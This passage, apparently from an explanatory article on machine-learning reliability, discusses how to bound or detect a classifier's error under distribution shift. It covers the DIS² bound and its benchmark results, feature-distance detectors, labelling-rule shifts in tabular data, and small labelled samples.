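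A poorly trained critic makes the bound too low. Training a critic to disagree with the model is harder with many classes than with two, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that the losses in earlier work produced less disagreement than their own, which lowers the critic's score for the class the model predicts relative to the average score of the other classes. They train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

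### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image benchmarks, including photographs, satellite images and tumour detection across hospitals. They compared it with methods that estimate the error from the model's confidence. One of these, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence level so that the share of training inputs below it equals the training error. It then estimates the deployment error as the share of deployment inputs below that level.

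The table gives the percentage of shifts where the true error did not exceed the prediction, and the average gap between the two in percentage points. It lists models trained with a domain-adversarial method, such as DANN, separately. DIS² used a confidence level of 99%.

| Method | Held, other training | Average gap | Held, domain-adversarial | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², critic on features | 100 | 28.1 | 100 | 19.2 |
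| DIS², critic on class scores | 98.9 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| DIS², class scores, no sampling term | 75.6 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 6.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6 | 6.9 | 18.3 | 8.1 |
| Average confidence | 12.2 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

The confidence methods came closer on average but usually underestimated the error. DIS² was more conservative. With a critic trained on the full features, a model with a true error of 20% would typically get a bound of about 48%, close to the 50% error of guessing between two classes. Training the critic on the model's class scores halved the gap between the bound and the true error, because a critic with fewer inputs has fewer ways to disagree with the model. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features varied most. The bound fell as they removed directions, but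 eventually it dropped below the true error for many shifts.

Small samples caused part of the gap. Some shifts had only 68 test images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points at 99% confidence.

Adding a margin can also make the confidence methods more cautious. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the margin on all benchmarks but one and tested it on the one left out. With a target of 95%, average thresholded confidence held for 94.4% of shifts, with the same average gap as DIS². But where it failed, it underestimated the error by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for DIS².

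These results do not prove that the assumption holds for a new shift. Apart from sampling error, making the assumption is equivalent to assuming the bound itself. A developer who later obtains labels from Q can sometimes confirm the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed it almost beyond doubt for 55.7% of the larger test sets with a critic on features, and for 25.7% with a critic on class scores. The test was inconclusive for the rest.

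### Features trained to hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training has a lower success rate because it makes training and deployment inputs hard to tell apart in feature space. Any critic can be used to detect the shift, by guessing "training" where it agrees with the model and "deployment" where it disagrees. If both kinds of input are equally common, the guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which is 64% for the critic in the worked case (Δ = 0.28). Features that make the two kinds of input indistinguishable therefore force Δ towards zero for every critic, whatever the true labels are.

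In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the two feature distributions are identical, so any critic disagrees with the model equally often on both. If the head makes no errors on the training data, DIS² would give a bound of zero plus sampling error, while the true deployment error is 100%. The bound is therefore least trustworthy when the developer has used the same unlabelled data to make the features match.

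### Distance as a warning sign

A simpler check measures how far each new input's features lie from the training features. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. A large distance may indicate an unfamiliar input, but it does not bound the error.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's training does not require it to learn features that would reveal new kinds of input. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. The classifier mislabels every dog, including those at a small distance from the training data.

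Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant directions can hide it. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed examples of the new data to find these directions, and the best directions for one new dataset worked less well for others.

Distance can even be smaller for shifted data than for data from the original source. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined 13 versions of a network that classifies skin lesions, trained with labels from one image collection and without labels from another. In all 13, the median distance was smaller for the unlabelled collection than for held-out images from the labelled one. Using distance to detect the unlabelled collection gave an AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance, but classifiers trained on the same features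 to distinguish the two collections reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81.

These networks had learned to make the two collections indistinguishable, so the failure may be less severe with ordinary training. Tran also tested only whether distance identifies the collection, not whether it predicts mistakes. A developer with unlabelled deployment images can train such a classifier, because the training requires only the source of each image. The classifier detects a shift better than raw distance does, but it doesn't measure how much the shift matters.

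The network also affects which shifts a distance can detect. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, modelled how CIFAR-10 images are distributed in the features of three pretrained networks, then flagged images with improbable features. The table gives the AUC for three kinds of new data.

| Network | House numbers (SVHN) | New object classes (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
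|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 barely detects corruption, but that could be an advantage, because if blur leaves the features almost unchanged, a head on those features will give almost the same answers as before. A missed shift is harmful only if the labels or the answers change. Bhuyan combined the three networks by raising an alarm when any one of them flagged an image as unusual, which gave an AUC of at least 0.94 on these shifts and on images of textures.

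Distance in feature space did correlate with error in *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025). Their network takes a whole dataset as input and estimates the mutual information between two variables, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each test dataset, they averaged the distances from its features to those of the ten nearest of 50,000 training datasets. The rank correlation between this average and the squared error was 0.68, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Mahalanobis distance predicted the error less well.

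All the datasets were synthetic, so Gritsai and colleagues knew the correct answers and could measure the correlation. The rule that links a dataset to its mutual information also never changes, because it is a mathematical definition. A hospital has neither advantage, so it would need labelled data from several earlier shifts to find out whether distance predicts its classifier's errors, and that relationship might still not hold for the next shift.

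### Changes that only labels reveal

If the labelling rule in feature space stays the same, a model's error can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. For the new scanner in the tissue example, that limit is 30 points. But if the diagnosis follows z2 on the new images, the labelling rule has changed, and the error rises by 50 points. The critic uses only the features, so it still gives a bound of 30%, which is false. A better critic would not help, because no fixed rule on these features has a larger discrepancy.

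Changes in the labelling rule appear to be common in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) introduced WhyShift, a collection of real shifts in tabular data, such as those between American states in census records. Across five datasets and 86,000 model configurations, labelling-rule changes were the most prevalent kind of shift. The retailer whose promotion reversed the meaning of large discounts is another example of such a change.

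One likely reason is that tables leave out much of what determines the label. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in different states because of local wages and prices, which the table doesn't record. But a photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it. The WhyShift study warns that many benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift. The high success rate of DIS² comes entirely from image datasets, so it may not carry over to tabular data, or to image features that have discarded relevant information.

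A small random sample of labels from Q avoids the problem. With 300 labelled deployment images, the true error is, with 95% confidence, at most 7.1 points above the observed error, so if the model gets 30 wrong, its error under Q is at most about 17%. This bound requires no radius, critic or assumption about the features, and it remains valid even if the labelling rule has changed since training. It covers only the period and place that the sample represents, so a later change would require new labels.
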